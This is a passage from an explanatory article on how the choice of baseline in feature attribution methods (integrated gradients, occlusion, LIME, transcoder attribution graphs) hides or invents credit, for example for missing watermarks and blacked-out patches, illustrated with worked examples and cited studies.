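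The loan example works only if the applicant knows how the bank chose the baseline. Otherwise, they could reasonably take zero credit for age to mean that the model ignored their age. A bank could use the same calculation to hide age discrimination, even with every number in its explanation correct.

So the definition is coherent, and the problem lies in how people read the result. A feature that the model never uses also gets zero, which Sundararajan and Najmi require in their Dummy axiom. An ordinary map shows both kinds of feature in the same dark colour, although only the unused one is irrelevant. A more accurate map would use a separate colour, meaning "not tested", for features that equal the baseline. A program could easily find these by comparing the input with the baseline. The map still wouldn't show what the model does with the corner, but an auditor would know that this information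 was missing.

### Moving the zero by changing the encoding

The baseline "all zeros" doesn't always mean black. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker et al., 2017) demonstrates this with two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first received pixels from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second received the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black was −1 and white was 0. The second network had the same weights as the first, with only its first-layer biases adjusted to cancel the shift. Both networks therefore gave the same answer for every digit, with 98.3% accuracy.

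The plain gradients were also identical, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros each produced different maps for the two networks. When Kindermans and colleagues used the lowest pixel value in the data as the baseline, integrated gradients gave the same map for both, because that value is black in either encoding.

In the example s = b − m, subtracting 1 from both features turns the unmarked X-ray from (1, 0) into (0, −1). The formula for the score stays the same because the two shifts cancel. With a baseline of (0, 0), the body now gets (0 − 0) × 1 = 0 and the mark gets (−1 − 0) × (−1) = 1. All the credit has moved from the body to the missing mark, although the model gives every image the same score as before. These are the numbers for the white baseline in the table, because (0, 0) is a white image in the new encoding.

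Kindermans and colleagues conclude that attribution methods should also satisfy input invariance, meaning that a change to the input that doesn't affect the model's behaviour should not affect the map. In one test, they added a chequerboard pattern to every image and again adjusted the network to cancel it, yet the pattern appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried. They also designed a shift from a hand-drawn cat to manipulate the map from gradient times input.

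These failures come from the rule for choosing the baseline, not from the formula. Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley both have what Sundararajan and Najmi call affine scale invariance, which means that changing a feature's units or zero point doesn't affect the attributions if the baseline is converted in the same way. A temperature input should get the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit. It will if the baseline is 0 °C in one case and 32 °F in the other, but not if it is the number 0 in both. Adding the chequerboard to the baseline as well would have removed it from the maps, because it would have cancelled out in xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

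It is easy to mistake a baseline of zero for a black image. Many image classifiers subtract the average colour of the training images from each pixel before the first layer. A baseline set to zero after that step is a greyish image, which changes which pixels receive no credit. Developers can avoid the confusion by converting the baseline back into a picture and publishing it with the map.

### Inactive features inside a network

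The same calculation causes problems for researchers who trace how a language model reaches an answer. They often train a second network, called a transcoder, to rewrite the activity in each layer as a long list of features. Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable, such as a familiar name. Only a few features are active on any prompt, and the rest have an activation of zero. An attribution graph, a technique from 2025, is a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the model's output.

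*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to Gemma-3-4b, a model that handles both images and text. The influence of feature s on a later feature or output t is

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of its connection to t on that prompt. This is gradient times input again, with a baseline of zero. An inactive feature has aₛ = 0, so its influence is zero however strong the connection is, and the graph leaves it out. The open-source program *circuit-tracer* likewise computes the effects of non-zero features only.

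Leaving inactive features out of the graph saves a lot of work, since a transcoder can have millions of features. But sometimes a model's answer depends on a feature being inactive. Language models can have a "can't answer" feature that is active by default when someone asks about a person, and features for familiar names suppress it. Suppose r is the activation of the "can't answer" feature, and the model's score for giving an answer is 4 − 3r. For an unknown name, r = 1 and the score is 1, and the feature's influence in the graph is 1 × (−3) = −3. For a familiar name, r = 0 and the score is 4, but the feature's influence is 0 × (−3) = 0.

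The graph for the familiar name also omits the connection from the name to the "can't answer" feature, because that feature isn't in the graph. A researcher therefore can't see how recognising the name allowed the model to answer. This is a particular problem if the model recognises a name but knows little about the person and makes something up, because explaining the mistake requires finding out why the "can't answer" feature was off.

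A different baseline can give such an input credit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B help match verbs with their subjects. They used pairs of sentences such as "The parents…" and "The parent…", and took each neuron's activation on one sentence as the baseline for the other. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0 for "parents" and 2 for "parent", and its gradient towards the plural verb is −1. For the sentence with "parents", the neuron gets (0 − 2) × (−1) = 2, instead of the 0 it would get with a baseline of zero, so its inactivity counts as evidence for the plural.

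Ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs, so Arora and colleagues also tested a baseline of zero. With that baseline, a neuron whose activation is zero receives no credit. Averaging over many sentences reduces this problem, because a neuron that is inactive in one sentence may be active in another, but it doesn't help explain a single answer. The neurons in this model use a smooth activation function and are seldom exactly zero, so a neuron with an activation near zero usually gets very little credit instead of none. Transcoder features are exactly zero more often, so they more often receive no credit.

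Another option is to compare each feature with its average activation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tests this with features from sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. It compares a score based only on a feature's activation at the last token of a text with the actual effect of altering that feature in the model. Setting a feature to zero had a noticeable effect in 548 cases. In 213 of them (39%), the feature was never active at the last token, so the score did not detect its effect. Those features must have been active earlier in the text, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Setting features to their averages instead eliminated these misses, but other errors remained.

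Using averages, however, gives nearly every inactive feature some credit. In a model with millions of features, a researcher would need another way to find the few whose inactivity matters. One possible filter is to look at which features tend to be active together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) uses such statistics to rank the connections between features, and the rankings modestly improved a model's predictions of which features would change an answer. The work is preliminary and was not aimed at finding inactive features. The ranking could be a poor way to find them, because a feature that reliably switches another off will rarely be active at the same time, so the strongest cases of suppression could rank near the bottom.

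Comparing two prompts is more promising. A researcher can ask the model about Michael Jordan and about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and include every feature that is active for either name. The "can't answer" feature will then appear in the comparison, even though it is inactive for Michael Jordan. But she has to choose the second prompt herself, so she needs some idea of what might be missing from the first.

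## What black, white, blurred and noise baselines do to a missing mark

Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any pixel that equals the baseline. One remedy is to choose another baseline, and researchers have proposed several that need no training data, including white, grey, blurred and random images. Most of these proposals address the narrower problem that a black baseline hides black objects. A baseline can reveal reliance on a missing mark only if it contains something the network detects as the mark, and hand-set baselines rarely do.

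### A mark made of several pixels

In the earlier example s = b − m, a single number stood for the whole mark. A real network has to recognise a mark from many pixels, and its detector may respond only when nearly all of them match. Suppose the mark is a solid block of k white pixels with values m₁ to mₖ, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the score for "unmarked" is

s = b − max(0, m₁ + … + mₖ − (k − 1))

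As before, b is 1 if the image shows a body. The second term, the mark detector, outputs 1 if all k pixels are white, because they sum to k, and 0 if any pixel is black, because the sum is then at most k − 1. With nine pixels, the detector outputs 0 unless their average brightness is above 8/9, or about 89%.

An unmarked X-ray with a black corner scores 1, and a marked one scores 0. The body and the mark affect the score separately, so completeness also holds for the mark alone. The total credit to the k pixels is the detector's output for the baseline minus its output for the input. The detector outputs 0 for the unmarked X-ray, so the missing mark's total credit equals the detector's output for the baseline.

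A white baseline turns the detector fully on, so the credit is 1. In a mid-grey baseline the pixels sum to k/2, which is too little to turn the detector on if k is at least 2, so the credit is 0.

For random noise, let uᵢ be the amount by which pixel i falls short of white. The detector outputs max(0, 1 − (u₁ + … + uₖ)), so it is on only if all the shortfalls together come to less than 1. If each pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, this happens with probability 1/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The sum of the shortfalls has density tᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! for t between 0 and 1, so the average output is

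∫₀¹ (1 − t) × tᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)! dt = 1/(k + 1)!

This is 1/6 for two pixels, 1/24 for three and about 0.0000003 for nine.

The table shows the total credit assigned to a nine-pixel mark under each of eight baselines. For the noise baselines, this is the average over many random images.

| Baseline | Recipe | Unmarked X-ray | Marked X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 for every pixel | 0 | −1 |
| White | 1 for every pixel | 1 | 0 |
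| Mid-grey | 0.5 for every pixel | 0 | −1 |
| Black and white | the average of the two maps | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Farthest valid colour | white where the input is dark, black where it is light | 1 | −1 |
| Blurred copy | a weighted average of each pixel's surroundings | 0 | −1 |
| Uniform noise | a random value from 0 to 1 for each pixel | 0.0000003 | about −1 |
| Gaussian noise | the input plus random noise, within the valid range | below 0.0000003 | about −1 |

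The blur here is strong enough to dim the mark below the detector's threshold. The Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 1, which equals the full range from black to white.

An X-ray scores 1 lower with the mark than without it. A map that reflected this would give the mark's pixels 1 when the mark is missing (the first column of numbers) and −1 when it is present (the second). Most of the baselines get only the second value right, so their maps show the mark's effect when it is visible but not when the network relies on its absence.

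### One colour for every pixel

Using a black baseline means assuming that nothing is there where the image is dark. This is nearly true for handwritten digits, where black means no ink. But Hesse and colleagues point out that black pixels in natural images can be meaningful.

Black is still the usual baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) both describe it as standard practice, though Sarpong and Commey call the all-zero baseline "often pathological" for images.

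*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) defends the black baseline, arguing that an all-zero image best matches how humans and models perceive images. It also rejects the advice that the baseline's score should be near zero, because in object detection some outputs are box coordinates, and a black image doesn't produce coordinates near zero. On this view, any baseline is allowed as long as people read the attribution as a comparison with that baseline. The view is consistent, but it doesn't help the auditor of the watermark network, because a black image has no watermark either.

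A white baseline is less common. *Best of both worlds* (2021) used one for most of its main results. It lists white as one of several "uninformative" baselines and acknowledges that the term is vague. White makes sense as missing information for dark ink on paper. On an X-ray, a white baseline leaves white pixels unchanged, including those of a visible white watermark, so the marked X-ray gets 0 in the table.

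The full credit that white gives to the missing mark depends on the mark being a solid white block. Suppose the mark also has a dark gap, like the hole in a letter O, and the detector subtracts the value g of the gap pixel:

s = b − max(0, m₁ + … + mₖ − g − (k − 1))

In a white image the gap is white too, so the detector's input is k − 1 − (k − 1) = 0 and it stays off. The gap and the block darken together along the path from the white image to the black corner, so the detector stays off there too and the missing mark gets no credit. Letters, digits and logos have dark gaps or edges, so a white baseline would probably miss most real watermarks.

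Choosing a mid-grey baseline assumes that the middle of the range favours neither dark nor light. Pure black and pure white pixels both differ from it by 0.5, the largest difference possible. It hides mid-grey objects instead of black or white ones. In the example with a single number m, the grey baseline gave the missing mark half the credit, because half a mark lowered the score half as much as a full one. The nine-pixel detector doesn't treat nine grey pixels as half a mark, so the missing mark gets no credit.

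### Black whales and dark skin lesions

The killer whale described earlier, whose black parts disappear from the map when the baseline is black, comes from a 2020 experiment with Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier with more than 80% accuracy. The model identified the whale correctly and confidently. An interactive figure in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* lets readers choose a baseline colour from the picture, and that colour goes dark in the map. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) had shown the same failure with black pixels in Inception V4 and noted that any constant baseline has this problem.

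In the whale example, Inception V4 might have relied on the black skin, or it might have used only the white patches and the outline. The map would leave out purely black pixels in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

In medical images, a black baseline can hide the disease. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, trained a network to distinguish melanoma from two kinds of benign skin lesion. They rejected a black baseline because melanomas are often very dark, so the difference between the lesion and the baseline would be close to zero and the lesion would get almost no credit. They argued this from the formula and didn't test it. For their maps, they used uniform and Gaussian noise instead.

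That choice made sense for dark lesions, but the whale and the lesion are both visible in their images. An attribution method can credit them if the baseline simply has a different colour at those pixels, whereas it can credit a missing watermark only if the baseline has the right colours at many pixels at once.

### Combining two colours

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) tried to solve the colour problem by computing integrated gradients twice, once from black and once from white. In their photograph of a black beetle, the map from the black baseline highlights bright background pixels and misses the centre of the beetle, whereas the combined map covers both dark and bright pixels. They reasoned that a pixel with value x differs from black by x and from white by 1 − x, so the two distances always add up to 1 and every pixel has an equal chance of receiving credit.

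The argument overlooks the signs. The factor in integrated gradients is x − 0 for black but x − 1 for white, which is negative. If a pixel has the same average gradient g on both paths, the average of its two attributions is

(x × g + (x − 1) × g) / 2 = (x − 0.5) × g

A mid-grey baseline would give the same result if the average gradient were also g, and that result is zero for a mid-grey pixel. In a real network the gradients differ between the two paths, so the attributions seldom cancel completely, but combining black and white still partly moves the blind spot to grey. Adding the absolute values would avoid the cancellation, but the map would no longer show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score.

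*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) found that using black and white baselines together was generally better than using black alone. With both, a solid white mark gets half the credit whether it is missing or visible, but a white mark with a dark gap in it gets none when it is missing.

The maximum distance baseline in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* removes the colour problem more thoroughly by setting each pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from the input. Every pixel then differs from the baseline by at least 0.5, so none gets zero credit merely because of its colour.

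However, this baseline contains a lot of information about the original. For an X-ray, it would be a harsh negative with the outline of the lungs still visible, so it hardly represents missing information. It is the only baseline in the table that gives the right credit for both X-rays, but this too depends on the mark being a solid block. The negative of a black corner is plain white, so the absence of a mark with a dark gap again gets no credit.

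*Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (Akhtar and Jalwana, 2023) proposes a milder rule. Each baseline pixel must differ from the input by a minimum amount, and the network must give the baseline nearly the same output as the input. The first condition helps with the beetle, but the second hinders the auditor. A watermark in the baseline would change the "healthy" score, so a baseline that meets the second condition for an unmarked X-ray will usually have no watermark either.

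### Why blur shows a visible mark and hides a missing one

A blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, so it represents missing information as missing detail. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this as attractive because it matches people's intuition about not being able to see something. The baseline also adapts to each image, so no single colour always gets zero credit.

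A blurred baseline can give credit to a visible mark but gives none to a missing one. In the black corner of an unmarked X-ray, every pixel and its neighbours are 0, so blurring changes nothing. The difference from the baseline is 0, and the corner gets no credit. If the corner has a white mark, a pixel in the mark has a value of 1, and blurring it with the surrounding black might give 0.3. The difference is 0.7, so the mark can receive plenty of credit. An auditor would see the mark highlighted on images from the specialist centre and nothing highlighted in the corner on images from the general hospital.

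Blurring leaves a plain area unchanged, whether it is black, grey or white, and a plain area is where people would put a watermark. If the corner is close to the body, a wide blur will spread some light into it, so the baseline will no longer match the image exactly. But the baseline then contains a grey smear, which the detector doesn't recognise as a mark.

A blurred baseline has a similar weakness with large, plain objects. Blurring changes their edges but barely changes their interiors, so the map tends to show an outline. A stronger blur reaches further into the object, but *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) notes that a blurred baseline approaches a constant value as the blur gets stronger. It then has the same problem as any other single-colour baseline.

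*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) uses blur along the whole path, not just for the baseline. Its method, Blur Integrated Gradients, starts from a copy so blurred that it should contain no information and gradually sharpens it. The path no longer passes through dim copies of the image, but *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* found that the method's maps still mostly highlighted the outlines of objects. Changing the path doesn't help with a missing mark either. Blurring only averages what is already in the picture, so none of the blurred copies of an unmarked X-ray should contain a watermark.

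### Why noise almost never contains the mark

A uniform noise baseline treats every value of a missing pixel as equally likely. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested noise as an alternative to black because it also contains no objects, although they thought black might show edges more cleanly. The lack of objects is a problem when a prediction depends on a missing watermark, because the noise won't contain the watermark either, except by a rare coincidence.

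With a nine-pixel mark, only about one noise image in 363,000 turns the detector on. If a researcher averages the maps from 500 noise images, there is a 0.14% chance that any of those maps shows attribution to the missing mark. Real watermarks often cover hundreds of pixels, so no practical number of noise images would be enough. Averaging over more images makes the map more stable, but the values settle very close to zero.

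This result depends on how selective the detector is. If each pixel of the mark lowered the score independently, uniform noise would contain half a mark on average, and the missing mark would get half the credit. A real detector probably falls between these two cases, since it may respond weakly to a faint or damaged watermark. But a network that recognises watermarks reliably should not respond strongly to random noise, so it should be closer to the selective case.

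Noise works much better for an object of a particular colour, because a black pixel differs from uniform noise by 0.5 on average. But with a single noise image, some input pixels nearly match the baseline by chance and get little credit. Kapishnikov and colleagues object that the map therefore changes with every run and can contain spurious patterns. Averaging over many noise images removes most of this random variation. However, if a pixel has value x and its gradient is always g, its average attribution is (x − 0.5) × g, the same as with a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels can still lose credit.

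Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel of the input, which treats the pixel's true value as uncertain but probably close to the observed one. In a black corner, this makes dark values more likely than light ones, so the baseline contains a white mark even less often than uniform noise does. If the noise is very faint, the baseline is a grainy copy of the input, with the mark present or missing as in the original X-ray, so even a visible mark receives little attribution.

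The skin images show why these two problems need different solutions. Hesse and colleagues note that in ISIC, a public collection of such images, coloured patches often appear alongside benign lesions. A network trained on them could use the absence of a patch as evidence that a lesion is malignant. A noise baseline would give credit to a dark lesion, as Margeloiu and colleagues wanted, but almost none to the missing patch.

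### Comparing baselines by removing pixels

The baselines give very different maps. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tried to compare them with ablation tests on 1,000 images that Inception V4 had classified correctly. For each baseline, the test ranked the pixels by importance, replaced the top-ranked ones, and recorded how far the network's score for the correct class fell. A steeper fall is supposed to mean a better map. One version of the test replaced the pixels with an average value, and another replaced them with blurred copies. A random ranking served as a control.

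Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training data did better than most others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the replacement was also blurred. A second kind of test replaced a box around the centre of the highlighted area. In this test, all the baselines performed about equally well and only slightly better than random noise, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

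These results can't determine which baseline is right, because the replacement value is itself an assumption about missingness, and each version of the test may favour baselines that share its assumption. In a similar test, Goh and colleagues replaced regions with uniform noise. On one network, integrated gradients scored 21.5 with a uniform noise baseline and 23.6 with a black one, where lower is better. Noise may be the better baseline, but the test also used noise as its replacement value, which may have favoured it.

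The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data. A score may fall because the network has lost important evidence or because the image is unfamiliar. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2017. Retraining the network on altered images makes them familiar, but the test then measures a different network. If two features carry the same information, the retrained network can use the one that the original did not use, and a correct map of the original network will look wrong.

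The results also depend on the settings. The 2020 comparison used 500 samples for every method, although a constant baseline needs fewer than a random one to give a stable map. It tested only one strength of blur and one of Gaussian noise, and describes these choices as somewhat arbitrary.

Later comparisons have produced different rankings. Haug and colleagues tested four attribution methods on five sets of tabular data, where uniform noise and the maximum distance baseline often did little or no better than a random ranking. They suggest that these baselines may be too far from real table entries. In a 2026 test on 500 photographs, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* scored integrated gradients at 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy, where higher is better.

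Myana and colleagues compared twelve baselines for their own method on two networks. Uniform noise reduced the overlap between the attribution map and the object by 31% on one network but gave the best overlap on the other. Black, white and other plain colours mostly gave similar results. Their method weights pixels by their squared gradients, whereas integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so the choice of colour may still matter there.

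When a model relies on absence, an ablation test can also rate a map that fails to show the missing mark above one that shows it. In the example of the unmarked X-ray and the solid nine-pixel mark, if the baseline is the same X-ray with the mark added, the map gives all the credit to the nine corner pixels. The test replaces those pixels with grey or with their blurred copy, but the corner still has no mark, so the score stays at 1 and the map appears worthless. With a black baseline, the map gives all the credit to the body. If the test changes b from 1 to an average value of 0.5, the score falls to 0.5 and the map appears good. For the corner map to appear good, the test would have to add the mark to the corner.

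## How an unrealistic baseline creates evidence of its own

A baseline can also cause the opposite error. When an attribution method replaces pixels, the network processes the replacement as part of the image. If the replacement looks like evidence for some class, the method can attribute the prediction to a region the network doesn't use. Jain, Salman and colleagues named this distortion missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022).

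### How a black square earns credit

Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a flatworm on sand. It recognises the worm by its shape, and the sand in the corner doesn't affect any class's score. An occlusion method paints the corner black. Crossword puzzles contain black squares, so the raw score for "crossword" rises. The probabilities must sum to 100%, so the probability of "flatworm" falls, and the method attributes this fall to the missing sand. The numbers below are invented.

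| Corner | Score for "flatworm" | Score for "crossword" | Probability of "flatworm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Black | 2 | 3 | 27% |

The sand gets 61 percentage points of credit, although replacing it with gravel would have changed nothing. Integrated gradients would make the same mistake if the baseline differed from the photograph only in the corner. Completeness would require the attributions to sum to 61 points, and only the corner pixels could receive any. Explaining the raw "flatworm" score avoids the error here, but wouldn't if black squares also lowered that score directly.

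The probability does fall when the corner turns black, so one could argue that the credit is correct. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the replacement causes the fall, but object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned to treat as evidence. If training contained nothing like the altered input, the model's response depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights.

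Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token, which never appeared in the training data for this task. Suppose one training run happens to give the mask token a 30% probability of being positive, and another gives it 70%. A word that both models rate at 80% then gets 50 percentage points of credit with the first model and 10 with the second, although the models agree about every real word.

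### Blacking out parts of photographs

Jain and colleagues measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each one into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed the patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. For every network, they ranked the patches by salience using a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50. They painted the patches black for ResNet-50 and deleted the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

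One of the photographs shows a flatworm, which both networks classified correctly. With some patches blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which ones. ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

The same thing happened across the whole set. On intact images, ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the 1,000 classes. After Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. ViT-S's predictions stayed roughly evenly spread.

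Blacking out half an image also removes real evidence, so some mistakes are expected. But ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of its new answers were far from the old ones in WordNet, a database of word meanings. If the network had only lost evidence, it should more often have chosen a similar animal or object.

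Jain and colleagues got similar results when they replaced black with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image, or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring the patches caused less bias, but it also removed less information, since people could still roughly recognise objects in fully blurred images. Very large patches also caused less bias, perhaps because they look less like a puzzle grid.

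### Explanations that depend on the colour

Jain and colleagues then examined how the bias affects LIME, one of the removal methods described earlier. They ran it with eight replacement colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two lists of patches that LIME ranked highest, dividing the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one.

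For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little more than random ones would. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, an agreement of roughly 5%. So an auditor who switched from a black fill to a red one could get a largely different explanation of the same prediction. LIME was explaining raw scores, so competition between the class probabilities can't have caused the disagreement.

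The explanations for ViT-S were identical for all eight colours only because deleting tokens involves no colour. A second experiment is better evidence that the explanations were informative. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. They compared the network's own explanation with one from a copy of the network trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random ranking.

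On ResNet-50, all four rankings changed the predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On ViT-S, the network's own explanation changed predictions fastest, followed by the retrained copy's, while the other two had little effect.

Retraining ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out largely fixed the problem, because the network had then seen black patches during training. But the resulting explanations apply only to the retrained network.

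### Dropping image tokens

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so a researcher who removes part of an image must fill the gap with other pixel values. In a vision transformer, each token encodes its patch's position as well as its content, and the later layers accept any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete some and leave the others unchanged.

The comparison between ResNet-50 and ViT-S changes both the architecture and the method of removal, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black patches. It was already much less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Dropping tokens therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

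*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) recommends a related technique for vision transformers, attention masking, which stops the network from using the removed tokens. It adds that this isn't yet common in medical imaging research.

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) used token dropping to search for shortcuts. They deleted each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and measured how far the probability of the correct class fell. They took it as a sign of a shortcut if the most influential tokens lay outside the box around the main object. The common causes they identified included watermarks and background artefacts.

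All these watermarks were visible. If the network relies on a watermark being absent, deleting the corner token of an unmarked X-ray doesn't reveal that reliance. The watermark detector is off whether the corner is unmarked or missing, so the "healthy" score doesn't change and the corner gets no credit. Token dropping prevents the false credit that a black square can create, but it doesn't test what would happen if the corner had a watermark.

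### Measuring and correcting the bias in newer work

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) tested whether image classifiers still give reliable probabilities when an explanation method alters their inputs. When a well-calibrated model gives answers an 80% probability, about 80% of them are correct. The table shows the largest calibration error they found across different amounts of replacement. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

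| Model | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with blur | Zeros, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.418 | 0.416 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.377 | 0.071 | 0.010 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 | 0.030 |

SigLIP, which matches images with text, had the lowest error with zeros, but it was still far from perfect. The correction, called ReCalX, divides the model's raw scores by a number that depends on how much of the input has been replaced. This makes the model less overconfident on altered images without changing which class scores highest.

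That limits what it can fix. In the flatworm example, dividing the scores for the blackened image by 2 raises the probability of "flatworm" from 27% to 38%. "Crossword" is still the top prediction, and if the probability of "flatworm" for the intact image stays at 88%, the sand still gets 50 points of undeserved credit.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* shows why the bias matters in medicine. A vision transformer correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan, but classified the scan as healthy after irrelevant parts were painted black, even though the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would count those irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour. Transformers can therefore still have this bias when researchers black out image patches instead of deleting the corresponding tokens.

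The bias can be measured by comparing how often the network chooses each class on altered and intact images. If qₖ is the fraction of altered images assigned to class k, and pₖ is the fraction of intact ones, the measure is

Σₖ qₖ × ln(qₖ / pₖ)

The KL divergence between the label fractions for altered and intact scans is zero if the fractions match. If a network labels 50% of intact scans "healthy" but 90% of altered ones, and labels the rest "tumour", the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. However, this measure misses errors that cancel out. If 20 scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" and 20 others switch the opposite way, it is still zero.

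The proposed correction, MCal, replaces the network's raw scores z with Wz + b, where W and b are fitted so that altered images tend to get the same class as the intact originals. Unlike ReCalX, MCal can change the predicted class. With MCal applied, LIME assigned less importance in selected brain scans to patches at the border, where tumours are less likely to be.

But MCal's only input is the scores, so it can't separate a drop in the "tumour" score caused by the black paint itself from one caused by the tumour being covered. It is trained to return the original class in both cases, so it may also hide some of the network's real reliance on what was removed.

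Some attribution methods create evidence more directly, because they search for a map that produces the desired output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checked whether such a search could make a network predict a chosen class from a completely black input. Without constraints, the search succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases on six networks. One of the constraints tested reduced the success rate to 0.1% or less on all six.

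### Removing words

Deleting a word from a sentence may produce text that is unfamiliar to a language model. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words, using the small language models BERT and RoBERTa. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method, so differences in accuracy had to come from the method.

Attention masking and the mask token worked best for removing words. On one sentiment task, replacing words with vectors of zeros left BERT up to 10.45 points less accurate than replacing them with the mask token. Training the models on sentences with missing words raised their accuracy on such sentences by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by only 0.7 points on ordinary ones.

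Researchers still disagree about how neutral a mask token is. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that black or grey fills can add artificial information to images, but assumes that replacing a word with a mask token does not create such artefacts. That assumption is safe only if the model has learned what the token means.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in text in which random tokens have been replaced by the mask token. The model therefore learns to treat the mask token as "no information at this position". A model trained only to predict the next word doesn't learn this.

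Even a well-learned mask token represents an unknown word, not the absence of a particular word. Suppose a spam filter trusts emails that contain no unsubscribe link. Masking words in a trusted email can't reveal this because there is no link to mask, so a researcher would have to add one.

### Inserting the real mark

False credit on an empty region is easy to mistake for absence-based reliance. If an empty corner of an image is bright on the attribution map for "healthy", an auditor who knows that networks can use missing marks may conclude that the network relies on the absence of a watermark there. But the corner may be bright only because the attribution method filled it with an unfamiliar grey square.

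She can distinguish these cases by pasting in the real watermark, as before, and comparing its effect with that of an irrelevant patch of the same size. The table gives the probability of "healthy" for three invented networks.

| Network | Unmarked corner | Grey square | Irrelevant patch | Real watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the missing watermark | 88% | 88% | 88% | 27% |
| Reacts to grey squares | 88% | 27% | 88% | 88% |
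| Reacts to any pasted patch | 88% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

An occlusion map with a grey fill would highlight the corner for the second and third networks but not for the first, the only one that relies on the missing watermark. Pasting in only the watermark would reveal that the first network relies on its absence, but would wrongly suggest the same of the third. Pasting in the irrelevant patch as well would distinguish these two networks.

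The irrelevant patch should resemble the watermark except in the features that make it a watermark. Shuffling the watermark's pixels keeps its colours and brightness but destroys its shape. Using different letters in the same font tests whether the network reacts to this watermark or to any text. If the irrelevant patch also lowers the score, the auditor should measure how much further the real watermark lowers it, preferably in raw scores, because probabilities change little near 0% or 100%.

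She still needs a watermark to insert. A bright corner might show her where to look, but not what is missing. She could cut candidate watermarks from the same corner of other hospitals' X-rays.

### What insertion has found

In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) ran a check of this kind on 20 ImageNet networks. Chinese watermarks are common in ImageNet's pictures of cartons, and earlier research had shown that networks associate the two. Bykov and colleagues added watermarks of seven random characters to 998 images, using Chinese, Latin or Hindi characters or Arabic numerals. For each class, they calculated how often a marked image got a higher raw score than an unmarked one. A value of 0.5 means the watermark makes no difference, and a value near 0 means it consistently lowers the score.

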